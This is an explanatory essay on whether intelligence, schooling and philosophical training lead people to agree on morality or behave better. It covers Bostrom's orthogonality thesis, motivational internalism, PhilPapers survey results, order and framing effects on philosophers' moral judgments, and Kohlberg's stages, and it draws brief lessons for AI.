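# Do Intelligence and Education Make People Agree on Morality or Behave Better? The Human Evidence and What It Shows About AI

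## The steps from intelligence to moral conduct

Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether greater intelligence makes an agent more moral, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about machines. Some hold that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out what is right and do it, while others hold that intelligence only makes an agent better at getting what it already wants. Much of the evidence comes from humans, who differ widely in intelligence and schooling and have left a long record of what they believed and did.

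Whether intelligence leads to moral conduct is still disputed. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the idea of a brilliant machine with a trivial aim highly unrealistic, because intelligence in living things evolved to serve values and comes with them. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung does not think that intelligence guarantees morality, but grants that the human record gives the idea some support, and mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists backed Nazi Germany. Sceptics point to clever, well-educated people who cheated, stole or killed.

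Such examples settle little, because several things have to go right between intelligence and good conduct, and a single life seldom shows which of them did. People often run together five claims:

1. Greater ability, or training, improves moral judgment.
2. Better moral judgment produces agreement.
3. Agreement reflects moral truth.
4. Moral belief produces motivation.
5. Motivation produces conduct.

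These steps do not form a single sequence. An agent can make a moral judgment, be motivated by it and act on it even if nobody else agrees with it or it is mistaken. Agreement and truth matter for whether the judgment was worth acting on.

Ordinary people readily infer good motives from intelligence. In one of the nine studies in Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), 353 British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, of high or low intelligence. They were told to understand intelligence strictly as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, but they still rated the more intelligent agent as more concerned to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They inferred moral knowledge even more strongly. After setting aside the variation explained by other factors in the design, the level of intelligence accounted for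 about half of the remaining variation in ratings of moral competence and about a sixth in ratings of moral motivation.

### An everyday case

Anna, a hypothetical woman, has concluded that eating meat is wrong. Her intelligence may have had nothing to do with how she reached that view. Perhaps she adopted it from her flatmates and then used her intelligence to find arguments for it, and with different flatmates would have found arguments for eating meat. She can still believe her conclusion sincerely, be moved by it, and stop buying meat.

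Suppose instead that she reached her view by reasoning carefully. Her brother, who is as able as she is and has read the same books about farming, may still decide that eating well-treated animals is fine, because he gives an animal's life less weight than she does. More reasoning might only make it clearer to both of them where they differ.

Even if everyone agreed on a moral question, they could all be wrong. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that people cannot make acts right by agreeing that they are, "any more than we can make bombs safe ...". People might come to agree about eating meat, for example, more because the price of beef changed than because of any argument. Nor does disagreement show that there is no moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that people disagree in virtually every field, including those where nobody doubts that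 there are facts. Some moral disputes come down to a dispute about something else, such as what a sheep can feel. In others, self-interest distorts somebody's view or the two sides are talking past each other.

Even if Anna is right about meat, she may sit down in a restaurant, believe that she ought not to eat the lamb, and feel no reluctance to eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives a similar example, in which some people who believe they have a duty to give to famine relief write a cheque to Oxfam and others feel no inclination to. Anna may also feel reluctant but order the lamb anyway because she is tired and it smells good, which philosophers call weakness of will.

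Her neighbour gave up meat because his doctor told him to. Anyone who records only what people eat will mistake this for a moral choice.

### Intelligence, education and moral behaviour

General intelligence is the ability common to different reasoning and problem-solving tests. Researchers usually measure it as IQ, a score that compares a person with others of the same age, with the average set at 100. In debates about AI, "intelligence" often has a somewhat different meaning, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The two overlap, but IQ tests don't involve carrying out a plan over several years.

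Education is an even less precise measure of ability. Most large data sets record years of schooling or the highest degree, which also depend on family money and school attendance laws, so a shepherd who left school at twelve may have a high IQ. Training in ethics is a small, specialized part of education. Most people get none, and a dentist may have spent twenty years in school without studying moral philosophy.

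The distinction matters because each of these would affect conduct in a different way. A high IQ might help through foresight, or through the jobs it opens. Schooling might help in these ways too, but it also keeps teenagers occupied during the day and puts them among classmates and teachers with particular manners and opinions. Only a course in ethics works on moral judgment directly. So evidence on whether longer schooling reduces theft would not show whether a seminar on Kant does, or vice versa.

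Moral agreement is the degree to which people give the same answers to moral questions, whether or not the answers are right. Moral convergence is movement towards agreement as people or societies learn and reason more. To study moral behaviour, a researcher has to state a norm, such as keeping promises or giving to charity, and check whether people follow it. Without a stated norm, people may disagree about what counts as moral behaviour, as Anna and her brother would about a vegetarian dinner. Good behaviour in this sense need not come from good motives. A grocer who gives the right change because cheating would drive customers away is engaging in what this field calls instrumental cooperation, which means that people cooperate because it benefits them.

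### Moral truth, motives and goals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. (Some philosophers use the term more broadly, for the view that moral claims are meant to state facts and that some of them do.) If realism is correct, there are moral truths for an intelligent mind to discover, but philosophers disagree about whether discovering them would motivate it to act.

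Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, though that motivation may be too weak to overcome depression or a stronger desire. Externalists think the judgment motivates only with the help of a separate desire, such as the desire to be a decent person. One argument for internalism is that people's motives tend to change when their moral judgments do. If Anna's brother talked her out of her view, her reluctance to order lamb would probably fade too. Michael Smith, an internalist, argues that externalists can explain this only by saying that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. He considers such a desire a kind of fetish, because good people care directly about the welfare of others. Externalists answer that a person can care both about doing right and about other people's welfare.

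Much of the argument concerns the amoralist, someone who seems to make moral judgments but is wholly unmoved by them. Psychopaths are the usual real-life candidates. Internalists tend to reply that such a person does not mean the words, like an unrepentant criminal who, wanting a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows he did wrong. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 41 per cent of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent externalism.

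Dung argues that internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate those who make them, does not show that intelligence leads to moral conduct. The argument from internalism is that if there are moral truths, and an intelligent enough agent would know them and be motivated by knowing them, then that agent must have at least some motive to be moral. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a system states that killing is wrong and then kills without hesitation, the internalist concludes that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the system still kills. The internalist would likewise say that a professor of ethics who has mastered the theory and does not care makes no sincere moral judgments, and the professor would still not care.

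The orthogonality thesis is the best-known statement that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. He allows some exceptions, since a system with very little intelligence could not hold very complex goals, and one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, because an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts. His example is a man, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next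 Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence, which someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence will not accept. He also claims only a possibility, so a tendency for more intelligent people to behave better, however strong, would not refute him. Nor does a single brilliant murderer show that there is no such tendency.

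### Socrates, Hume and Kant

In Plato's *Protagoras* (in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates attacks the common opinion that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He complains that people who hold this opinion think of knowledge as a slave that any other force can drag about. He first gets his listeners to agree that the good and the pleasant are the same. "He did evil because pleasure overcame him" then becomes "he did evil because the good overcame him", which is absurd. Socrates argues that the man must have accepted a greater evil for a smaller good because he measured them badly. Pleasures close at hand look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do. Someone who could measure them properly would not go wrong, so Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

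On this account, Anna never orders the lamb while knowing that it is the worse choice. But the argument depends heavily on equating good with pleasure, and its main examples of evil are the disease and poverty that later result from overindulgence. It works better for imprudence than for wrongs done to others, because Anna could measure her own future pleasures perfectly and find no reason in them to spare the lamb.

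The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) also called reason a slave. He argued that it serves the passions, by which he meant desires and emotions, and can never move anyone to act by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* distinguishes three arguments for this. First, reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects, and learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both. Second, reason cannot hold a passion back either, because that would take a contrary impulse, which reason cannot produce. What feels like reason restraining an urge is often another, calmer passion. Third, a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A Humean would expect a report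 on slaughterhouses to change Anna's diet only if she already cared about something it bears on, such as the suffering of animals.

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) gave reason far more authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he held that the supreme principle of morality is a principle of rationality that binds all rational agents whatever they want, so all immoral acts are irrational. He was not predicting that clever people would behave well. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, he contrasts a will that reason always determines with one that is also open to impulses. Human beings have such impulses, so they experience morality as a constraint. Kant also did not mean anything like IQ by reason. He thought intelligence was worth having only if it did not require giving up one's fundamental moral convictions, and he would have found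 no moral worth in the grocer's honest change.

Evidence that learned people often act against their own considered judgment would therefore be a problem for Socrates's view. Kant could accept it without changing his view, and Hume would look for an explanation in what those people wanted.

### How to read the statistics

Much of the evidence on human beings consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so even an r of 0.3 leaves 91 per cent of the variation unaccounted for.

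Imagine 200 people, half from well-off families and half from poor ones, in a country where going to university has no effect at all on crime:

| Family | University | People | With a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off | Yes | 80 | 4 |
| Well-off | No | 20 | 1 |
| Poor | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| Poor | No | 80 | 16 |

Of the 100 graduates, 8 have a conviction; of the 100 others, 17 do. The correlation between university and conviction is about -0.14. But the conviction rate is 5 per cent in well-off families and 20 per cent in poor ones, with or without a degree, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that degrees halve crime. Family background is a confounder, a third factor that influences both things being compared and can create or distort a link between them. Comparisons of AI models have a confounder too. More capable models on the market tend to match human moral intuitions better,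 but Myers and Everett credit this largely to the safety training that developers give them, since capable models without it do not show the same alignment.

Another 200 people from the same country would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. Here the interval runs from about -0.27 to just above zero. Because it includes zero, researchers would call this a null result, meaning that the data do not rule out the absence of a link, but they do not rule out a correlation of -0.27 either. With 2,000 people in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between about -0.18 and -0.09, and the result would no longer be null. A null result is therefore good evidence that any link is small only when it comes from a large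 study with a narrow interval around zero.

With the larger sample, researchers still wouldn't account for family background, so they would only measure more precisely a difference that university did not cause. To find causes, researchers compare people of similar background or, better, assign them to a course by lottery, which makes the groups alike on average even in ways nobody thought to measure.

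Selection, the way people come to be in a study, can also mislead. Suppose a college admits applicants who have either high test scores or an outstanding record of voluntary work. Few of its students will be weak on both, so the clever students will look less public-spirited than the rest, even if the two qualities are unrelated among the applicants. Professors have been selected in a similar way, over more stages. Because nearly all of them are able and highly educated, comparing departments can show what is associated with a speciality, but very little about the effects of intelligence across the whole population.

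## How far professional philosophers agree, and how steady their moral judgments are

If ability and study led people to the same moral views, professional philosophers should be among the first to agree. Nearly all of them have doctorates, their job involves making and assessing arguments, and many have worked on moral questions for decades.

The PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020 collected professional philosophers' views. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the second survey, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Each respondent answered 40 main questions and at least ten of a further 60. Respondents could accept a view, lean towards it, endorse several views or write in their own. The published percentages combine those who accept a view with those who lean towards it.

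The respondents are not representative of the world's thinkers. Outside six English-speaking countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only philosophers who publish in English. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and four in five placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments. Only about a fifth were women, and men were more likely than women to respond. Reweighting the answers by gender and specialism moved few figures by more than three points, but it could not correct for anything else that made some people more likely to respond.

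### Theory and practice

Normative ethics is the search for a general account of what makes acts right. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Deontologists think duties and rights can rule out an act even when it would have the best results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. In the 2020 survey, 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards deontology, 30.6 per cent consequentialism and 37.0 per cent virtue ethics. Some respondents endorsed more than one theory. Counting only those who chose a single theory, the figures were 19.7, 21.4 and 25.0 per cent. There was more agreement about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, with 62.1 per cent for it and 26.1 per cent against.

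Philosophers agreed much more on some practical questions. About 1,100 of them answered optional or randomly assigned questions on abortion and capital punishment. Of these, 81.7 per cent called first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances and 13.1 per cent impermissible, while 75.1 per cent called capital punishment impermissible and 17.7 per cent permissible. People with different moral theories can agree on such questions. A consequentialist may oppose executions because they do not deter murderers, a deontologist because the state has no right to kill a prisoner, and a virtue ethicist because they encourage vengefulness. Respondents were more divided about food, with 48.0 per cent accepting eating meat, 26.5 per cent favouring vegetarianism and 18.4 per cent favouring veganism.

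The survey also included two well-known thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge above the track. Both actions would kill one person to save five, but 63.4 per cent of respondents thought one ought to turn the trolley and only 22.0 per cent thought one ought to push the man.

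### How likely two philosophers are to agree

One way to compare these questions is by the chance that two randomly chosen respondents hold the same view. For abortion, the chance that both call it permissible is 0.817 × 0.817, or about 67 per cent, and the chance that both call it impermissible is 0.131 × 0.131, or a little under 2 per cent, which gives a total of about 68 per cent. The total leaves out people who gave some other answer, since two people who reject both options may not agree with each other. For normative theory, the same calculation gives about 15 per cent, using the share of all respondents who chose each theory alone.

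The gap is partly due to how agreement is measured. A third of respondents did not choose exactly one of the three theories, and a question with three answers leaves more room for disagreement than one with two. The second column of figures below therefore covers only those who chose a listed answer, and the last column shows what an even split among them would give.

| Question | All respondents (%) | Those who chose a listed answer (%) | Even split (%) |
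|---|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | 68 | 76 | 50 |
| Capital punishment | 60 | 69 | 50 |
| Turning the trolley | 42 | 71 | 50 |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | 36 | 60 | 50 |
| Eating animals | 33 | 39 | 33 |
| Moral realism | 45 | 58 | 50 |
| Normative theory | 15 | 34 | 33 |
| Existence of God | 48 | 66 | 50 |
| Whether the mind is physical | 37 | 53 | 50 |
| Free will | 40 | 50 | 33 |
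| Interpretation of quantum mechanics | 10 | 26 | 25 |

Philosophers do not disagree unusually often about ethics compared with other parts of philosophy. Two respondents are more likely to agree about moral realism than about physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and more likely to agree about abortion than about whether God exists. Normative theory is an exception, with philosophers split almost evenly among three camps. But they are just as evenly split over how to interpret quantum mechanics, and few people would take that as proof that there is nothing to find out about the physical world.

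### Changes since 2009

To follow opinion over time, Bourget and Chalmers compared about a hundred departments in 2009 with a similar group in 2020. Moral realism rose from 56.4 to 59.9 per cent in these departments, while anti-realism fell from 27.7 to 25.8. They measured change by "swing", the change in a view's relative strength, which is the percentage who hold it minus the average percentage for all the answers on offer. Realism was 14.35 points above the average in 2009 and 17.05 points above in 2020, a swing of 2.7. Subtracting the average is useful because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several views, which lowered the share of single answers on many questions.

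These figures show little sign of moral convergence over eleven years, though that is a short time in philosophy. The chance that two respondents agreed about moral realism rose from 39 to 43 per cent, but it fell from 47 to 45 per cent for the trolley problem and from 16 to 13 per cent for normative theory. Some of the fall for normative theory comes from the change in the form.

Most of the swings among philosophers who answered both surveys were under 2 per cent. Bourget and Chalmers think this supports the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. A small swing can hide individual changes, since a deontologist who turns consequentialist cancels out a consequentialist who goes the other way. The largest swing in this group concerned a moral case. The share who would turn the trolley fell from 74.8 to 67.4 per cent, and the share who wouldn't turn it rose from 6.2 to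 10.7 per cent.

The balance of opinion in departments can also change without anybody being persuaded, though someone who saw only the totals might credit argument. Across the comparable departments, externalism about moral motivation overtook internalism between 2009 and 2020. Among the people who answered in both years, the two views were exactly tied each time, so the shift must have come largely from differences in who answered, including new colleagues who arrived with different opinions.

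### From disagreement to anti-realism

Some philosophers think that the division over normative theory shows that there are no moral facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, they give special weight to disputes among philosophers because philosophers have reflected systematically on moral issues. Ignorance and haste are less plausible explanations for a dispute that philosophers have carried on for two hundred years than for a casual argument.

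Brian Leiter sets out such an argument, drawn from Friedrich Nietzsche, in the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010). Philosophers since Plato have carefully defended incompatible first principles without reaching general agreement. Leiter explains this by saying that there are no facts about which principle is right. People differ in their psychological needs, so almost any set of premises will appeal to somebody, and a skilled philosopher can build an apparently sound case on it. Realists have more to explain, because they must suppose that moral facts exist, that a great many rational and well-informed people have failed to detect them, and that long inquiry in favourable conditions has not produced the agreement it produced in chemistry.

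This is an inference to the best explanation, so its force depends on how good the other explanations are. One is that first principles are the hardest part of the subject. A false theory of right action makes no prediction that an experiment could refute, whereas experiments eventually expose a false theory in chemistry. Surveys also make philosophers look more divided than they are, because they leave out settled questions. Bourget and Chalmers, for example, did not ask whether one may torture children for fun. They looked for questions that were familiar to at least half of the people they invited and that suited a multiple-choice form.

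Ralph Wedgwood presses this point in a reply that the National Humanities Center published with Leiter's essay. He writes that moral philosophers all agree that people should normally keep promises, help those in need, and refrain from lying, killing and torture. Leiter concludes that there are no objective moral truths of any kind, but his evidence concerns only disagreement about foundations. Wedgwood overstates the agreement when he adds that runaway trolleys are almost the only concrete cases that divide rival theorists, since the figures for meat show another division. Still, anyone who judged moral philosophers only by their disputes would badly underestimate how much they agree.

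The profession also rewards dissent. A young philosopher is more likely to get a publishable paper from finding a flaw in a famous argument than from being convinced by it. Wedgwood observes that philosophers often defend positions they are not sure of. In his example, a philosopher gives two theories a 30 per cent chance each of being true and a third theory 40 per cent. This philosopher can reasonably develop the third theory and argue for it in public while thinking it more likely false than true. The survey would count such a person as leaning towards the theory, together with colleagues who have no doubts about it.

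Philosophers may also disagree because they start with different intuitions. They commonly test a theory against their judgments about particular cases and adjust each to fit the other. Two people who begin with different judgments can both do this without making a mistake and end up with different theories. In the survey, consequentialists were more willing to push the man off the footbridge, with a correlation of 0.42. The theory may have changed their view of the case, or people who never much minded pushing him may have found consequentialism easy to accept. The explanation from starting intuitions is close to Leiter's, but it leaves open whether some starting points are better than others.

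Leiter considers the objection that his argument would also justify scepticism about knowledge, time and the mind, since philosophers disagree just as stubbornly about those. The figures for physicalism give the objection some force. He replies that Nietzsche could accept this wider scepticism, because Nietzsche thought that a philosopher's metaphysics grows out of moral aims. That reply is consistent, but it makes the argument much harder to accept for anyone who believes, say, that there is a fact about whether the mind is physical.

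Wedgwood calls the argument from disagreement to anti-realism self-defeating, because philosophers also disagree about whether that argument works. Leiter replies that the dispute over the argument is very recent, and that people whose careers depend on moral theory have an obvious motive to resist his conclusion. Any group with a stake in a question, including sceptics, could be suspected of a similar motive.

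Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends a strong form of realism against several versions of the argument from disagreement. The simplest version says that the ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible, that people now think it impermissible, and that there is therefore no objective truth about it. Enoch points out that this follows only if neither side was mistaken, which no realist will grant. Another version assumes that moral truths, if there were any, would be self-evident to anyone who understood them. Realists can deny this, but Enoch admits that they then need some other account of how people come to know moral truths. They also can no longer assume that a sufficiently clever thinker would just see the answer.

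Enoch thinks realists must answer the explanatory version of the argument, the kind Leiter uses, but have no reason to think they can't. He concludes that moral disagreement by itself counts for almost nothing against realism, and says he is puzzled that so many good philosophers think otherwise. He also notes that realists need only claim that some moral truths are objective, which a permanent deadlock over one question would not refute.

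The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues for a more modest conclusion: most people's views on such matters as abortion, eating meat and the death penalty don't amount to knowledge, because others who seem no more likely to be wrong reject them. She compares this to two equally reliable people who remember different departure times for a train. Neither of them knows when it leaves, even though there is a correct answer.

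The force of McGrath's argument depends largely on how many people hold each view. If six friends remember one time and a seventh remembers another, the six may reasonably suspect that the seventh is mistaken. Philosophers who think first-trimester abortion is permissible outnumber those who think it is impermissible by about six to one, but no normative theory has majority support. The argument therefore casts more doubt on the theories than on some of the practical conclusions.

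Derek Parfit hoped that the theories themselves would turn out to agree. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists, who ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. He thought the best version of each theory condemns any act forbidden by the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Roger Crisp thinks agreement would be unlikely even if elements of different theories were combined. Parfit's three theories also leave out virtue ethics, the most popular theory in the survey, so agreement among them would not include a large part of the profession.

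### Shared reasons or a shared background

When people agree because they all relied on the same mistaken source, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion. Philosophers' moral agreement may have this weakness, because many of them share religious and political views that could bias their judgments in the same direction. In the survey, 66.9 per cent were atheists and 18.9 per cent theists, and 53.0 per cent favoured socialism against 29.5 per cent for capitalism.

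Philosophers' agreement on abortion has a lot to do with religion. The correlation between believing in God and thinking abortion permissible was -0.65, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation. Bourget and Chalmers's list of the strongest correlations between answers, down to 0.35, links views about abortion to views about God, the mind, gender and genetic engineering, but to none of the three normative theories. So the agreement seems to owe more to a shared picture of what human beings are than to a shared theory of right action. It would probably be a good deal weaker in a profession with as many theists as atheists.

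That does not make it unreasoned, but philosophers who give the same survey answer may have reached it in different ways. One may have given up belief in God after years of thought and then worked out what this implies about embryos. Another may have grown up among secular liberals and never seriously considered anything else.

When specialists in a question hold different views from other philosophers, the difference doesn't show whether study changed their views or their views led them to the subject. Among philosophers of religion who chose an answer, 78 per cent were theists, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. The arguments for God may be more convincing when studied closely, but it seems at least as likely that believers are drawn to the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data cannot show which way the influence runs. The same doubt applies when ethicists take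 a stricter view of eating meat than their colleagues do.

Views on capital punishment also varied weakly with nationality. American respondents were somewhat more likely to accept it (r = 0.18) and Europeans somewhat less (r = -0.19), in line with the laws they grew up under. But following national custom cannot explain 75 per cent opposition in a sample where Americans are the largest group. A stronger test would be whether philosophers who differ in both religion and politics agree.

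### The order of the questions

Influences much smaller than a person's lifelong background can also shift moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical cases and varied the order. Some pairs resembled the trolley and footbridge cases. Others contrasted a harmful act with a harmful omission, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. Still others concerned moral luck, as when one drunk driver kills somebody and another gets home safely. Order shifted the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

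The order in which the philosophers judged the cases also affected the principles they endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than turning the trolley. Of the philosophers who judged the side-track case first, 62 per cent went on to endorse the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who judged the pushing case first.

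In 2015 the same two researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, looked for conditions that would make the effect go away. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two runaway-boxcar cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone saw Switch, the side-track case. Half also saw Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, and the others saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

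Turning the boxcar (Switch) received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed one of the other cases. This shift, from mild approval to mild disapproval, was 0.62 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The effect on Push was much smaller, at 0.18. People seem to hold firmly that shoving someone under a boxcar is bad, and then judge Switch more harshly to match. Among all participants who saw both cases, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did when it came second.

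Philosophers showed about the same order effects as everyone else. The study was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups in ratings of single cases, so the lack of one is some evidence that the groups are similar. In one analysis philosophers had a slight advantage, but it was within the range of chance. Professors who specialised in ethics did no better. When Switch came first, 26 per cent of them rated the two cases the same, and when it came second, 56 per cent did. For the other philosophers, the change was from 42 to 52 per cent. That comparison included only 99 specialists, too few to conclude that ethicists are less steady than other philosophers.

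The second experiment tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving none. On average both save 200. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the wording was about people being saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the wording was about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

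Asking people to think harder did not make their judgments steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 for the others, but were just as easily swayed. Philosophers were also just as easily swayed when they already knew the cases, called themselves experts on them, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

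One earlier result did not hold up in 2015, when the order of the cases made no clear difference to philosophers' support for double effect (59 per cent one way and 62 per cent the other). The PhilPapers data also suggest that judgments about the trolley cases are unusually sensitive to order. Among respondents who would not push the man off the footbridge, 32.9 per cent also refused to turn the trolley if they had seen the footbridge case first, compared with 16.5 per cent if they had seen it second. But Bourget and Chalmers found no reliable order effect in any of nine other pairs of related questions, including one that paired the footbridge case with the choice of normative theory. The order of questions may change a philosopher's verdict on an unusual case without changing which theory they hold.

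### The expertise defence

Many moral philosophers use judgments about cases as evidence for or against theories, so it matters whether those judgments are reliable. When experiments showed that the order and wording of cases swayed untrained people, some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better, an argument known as the expertise defence. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that its supporters often compare philosophy with other subjects. They argue that ordinary people's confusion about physics is no reason to doubt physicists' judgment, so ordinary people's confusion about moral cases should not count against philosophers.

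The comparison gives a reason for testing philosophers separately, and the results have mostly counted against the defence. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested a wider range of influences, using five biases known from research on decisions. They wrote a moral scenario for each bias and gave all five to moral philosophers and laypeople, in versions meant to raise or lower agreement with a claim. In one scenario, Focus, a man on a pier can make a noise to distract a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five "being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed".

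Across the five scenarios combined, the wording influenced both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the individual scenarios, only the one modelled on the disease problem clearly swayed the philosophers, while both that one and the shark case swayed laypeople. One of the five biases, judging one's own acts differently from other people's, did not clearly appear in either group.

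The shark case is the best evidence that philosophers have an advantage, but it is fragile. Running several tests raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke. Wiegmann acknowledged that the Focus result would not be significant after correcting for this, though he would still bet that it is real. Horvath and Wiegmann think the evidence could at most support a piecemeal defence, in which experiments establish that philosophers resist particular influences in particular circumstances. Philosophers could not work out which influences those are by reflection alone.

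Another reply is that the supposed biases are not errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss a suggestion by the psychologist David Mandel that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to choose the sure thing when the options are described as people saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. But then the wording should have affected answers as much in the second scenario as in the first, and instead answers moved towards an even split. Experts should also have been less prone to the misreading. The order of two boxcar stories is even harder to defend as a good reason for a moral verdict.

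Rini raises a different objection, that familiar cases make a poor test. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for ten years may be recalling an old opinion or trying to stay consistent with a published one, while a layperson is judging afresh, so the two may be doing different tasks. This is a fair criticism of comparing the groups, but it does not explain why the order of presentation would change an old opinion, especially among philosophers who described their opinions as stable.

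The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that philosophers' expertise lies in how they test their first judgments. They normally compare a case with related ones, set it against a theory, publish, and give up verdicts that don't hold up to colleagues' criticism. An experiment that records only a first response misses most of this. The participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect did try some of it, and their judgments were no steadier, but they had only a minute and a half alone at a computer, compared with a year of seminars and referees' reports. The longer process has not produced agreement on normative theory, and whether it makes judgments steadier is an open question.

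*An empirical perspective on moral expertise* (2022), a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority think moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They widely accept that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems, but are more divided over whether philosophers are also better at judging them, though most think so. The evidence is better for the claim about analysis. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and in which philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers at weighing arguments. Those skills help a philosopher find flaws in someone else's argument for pushing the hiker, but they did not stop the ethics specialists from giving different answers when the order of the boxcar stories was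 swapped.

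## Intelligence, schooling and moral opinion in the general population

Professional philosophers are too alike in ability and education to show how either affects moral opinion. Psychologists have studied the question in the wider population since at least 1941, but according to *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a critical review of the field, many of their studies had problems in how researchers chose participants and measured intelligence. It is also easy to confuse two questions: whether more intelligent or better-educated people hold different moral views from others, and whether they agree more among themselves. These questions are different because a group's average opinion can shift a long way without its members' views becoming more alike.

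### Kohlberg's stages and the Defining Issues Test

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987) thought that moral reasoning matures through a fixed series of stages. He read people short dilemmas and asked what the person in the story should do, and why. In the most famous one, Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife, and he considers stealing it. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons and paid less attention to whether they thought Heinz should steal.

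| Stage | What the person appeals to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment | Heinz will go to prison |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | His wife would do the same for him |
| 3 | Approval and close relationships | A good husband would steal it |
| 4 | Law and social order | Nobody is safe if people steal whenever they have a good reason |
| 5 | Rights and rules that people could agree on | A law that lets her die needs changing |
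| 6 | Universal principles | Any human life matters more than property |

Kohlberg called the last two stages postconventional and considered them better as well as more mature. But two people who give the same kind of reason can still disagree about what Heinz should do, so even if everyone reached stage 5, they might not agree.

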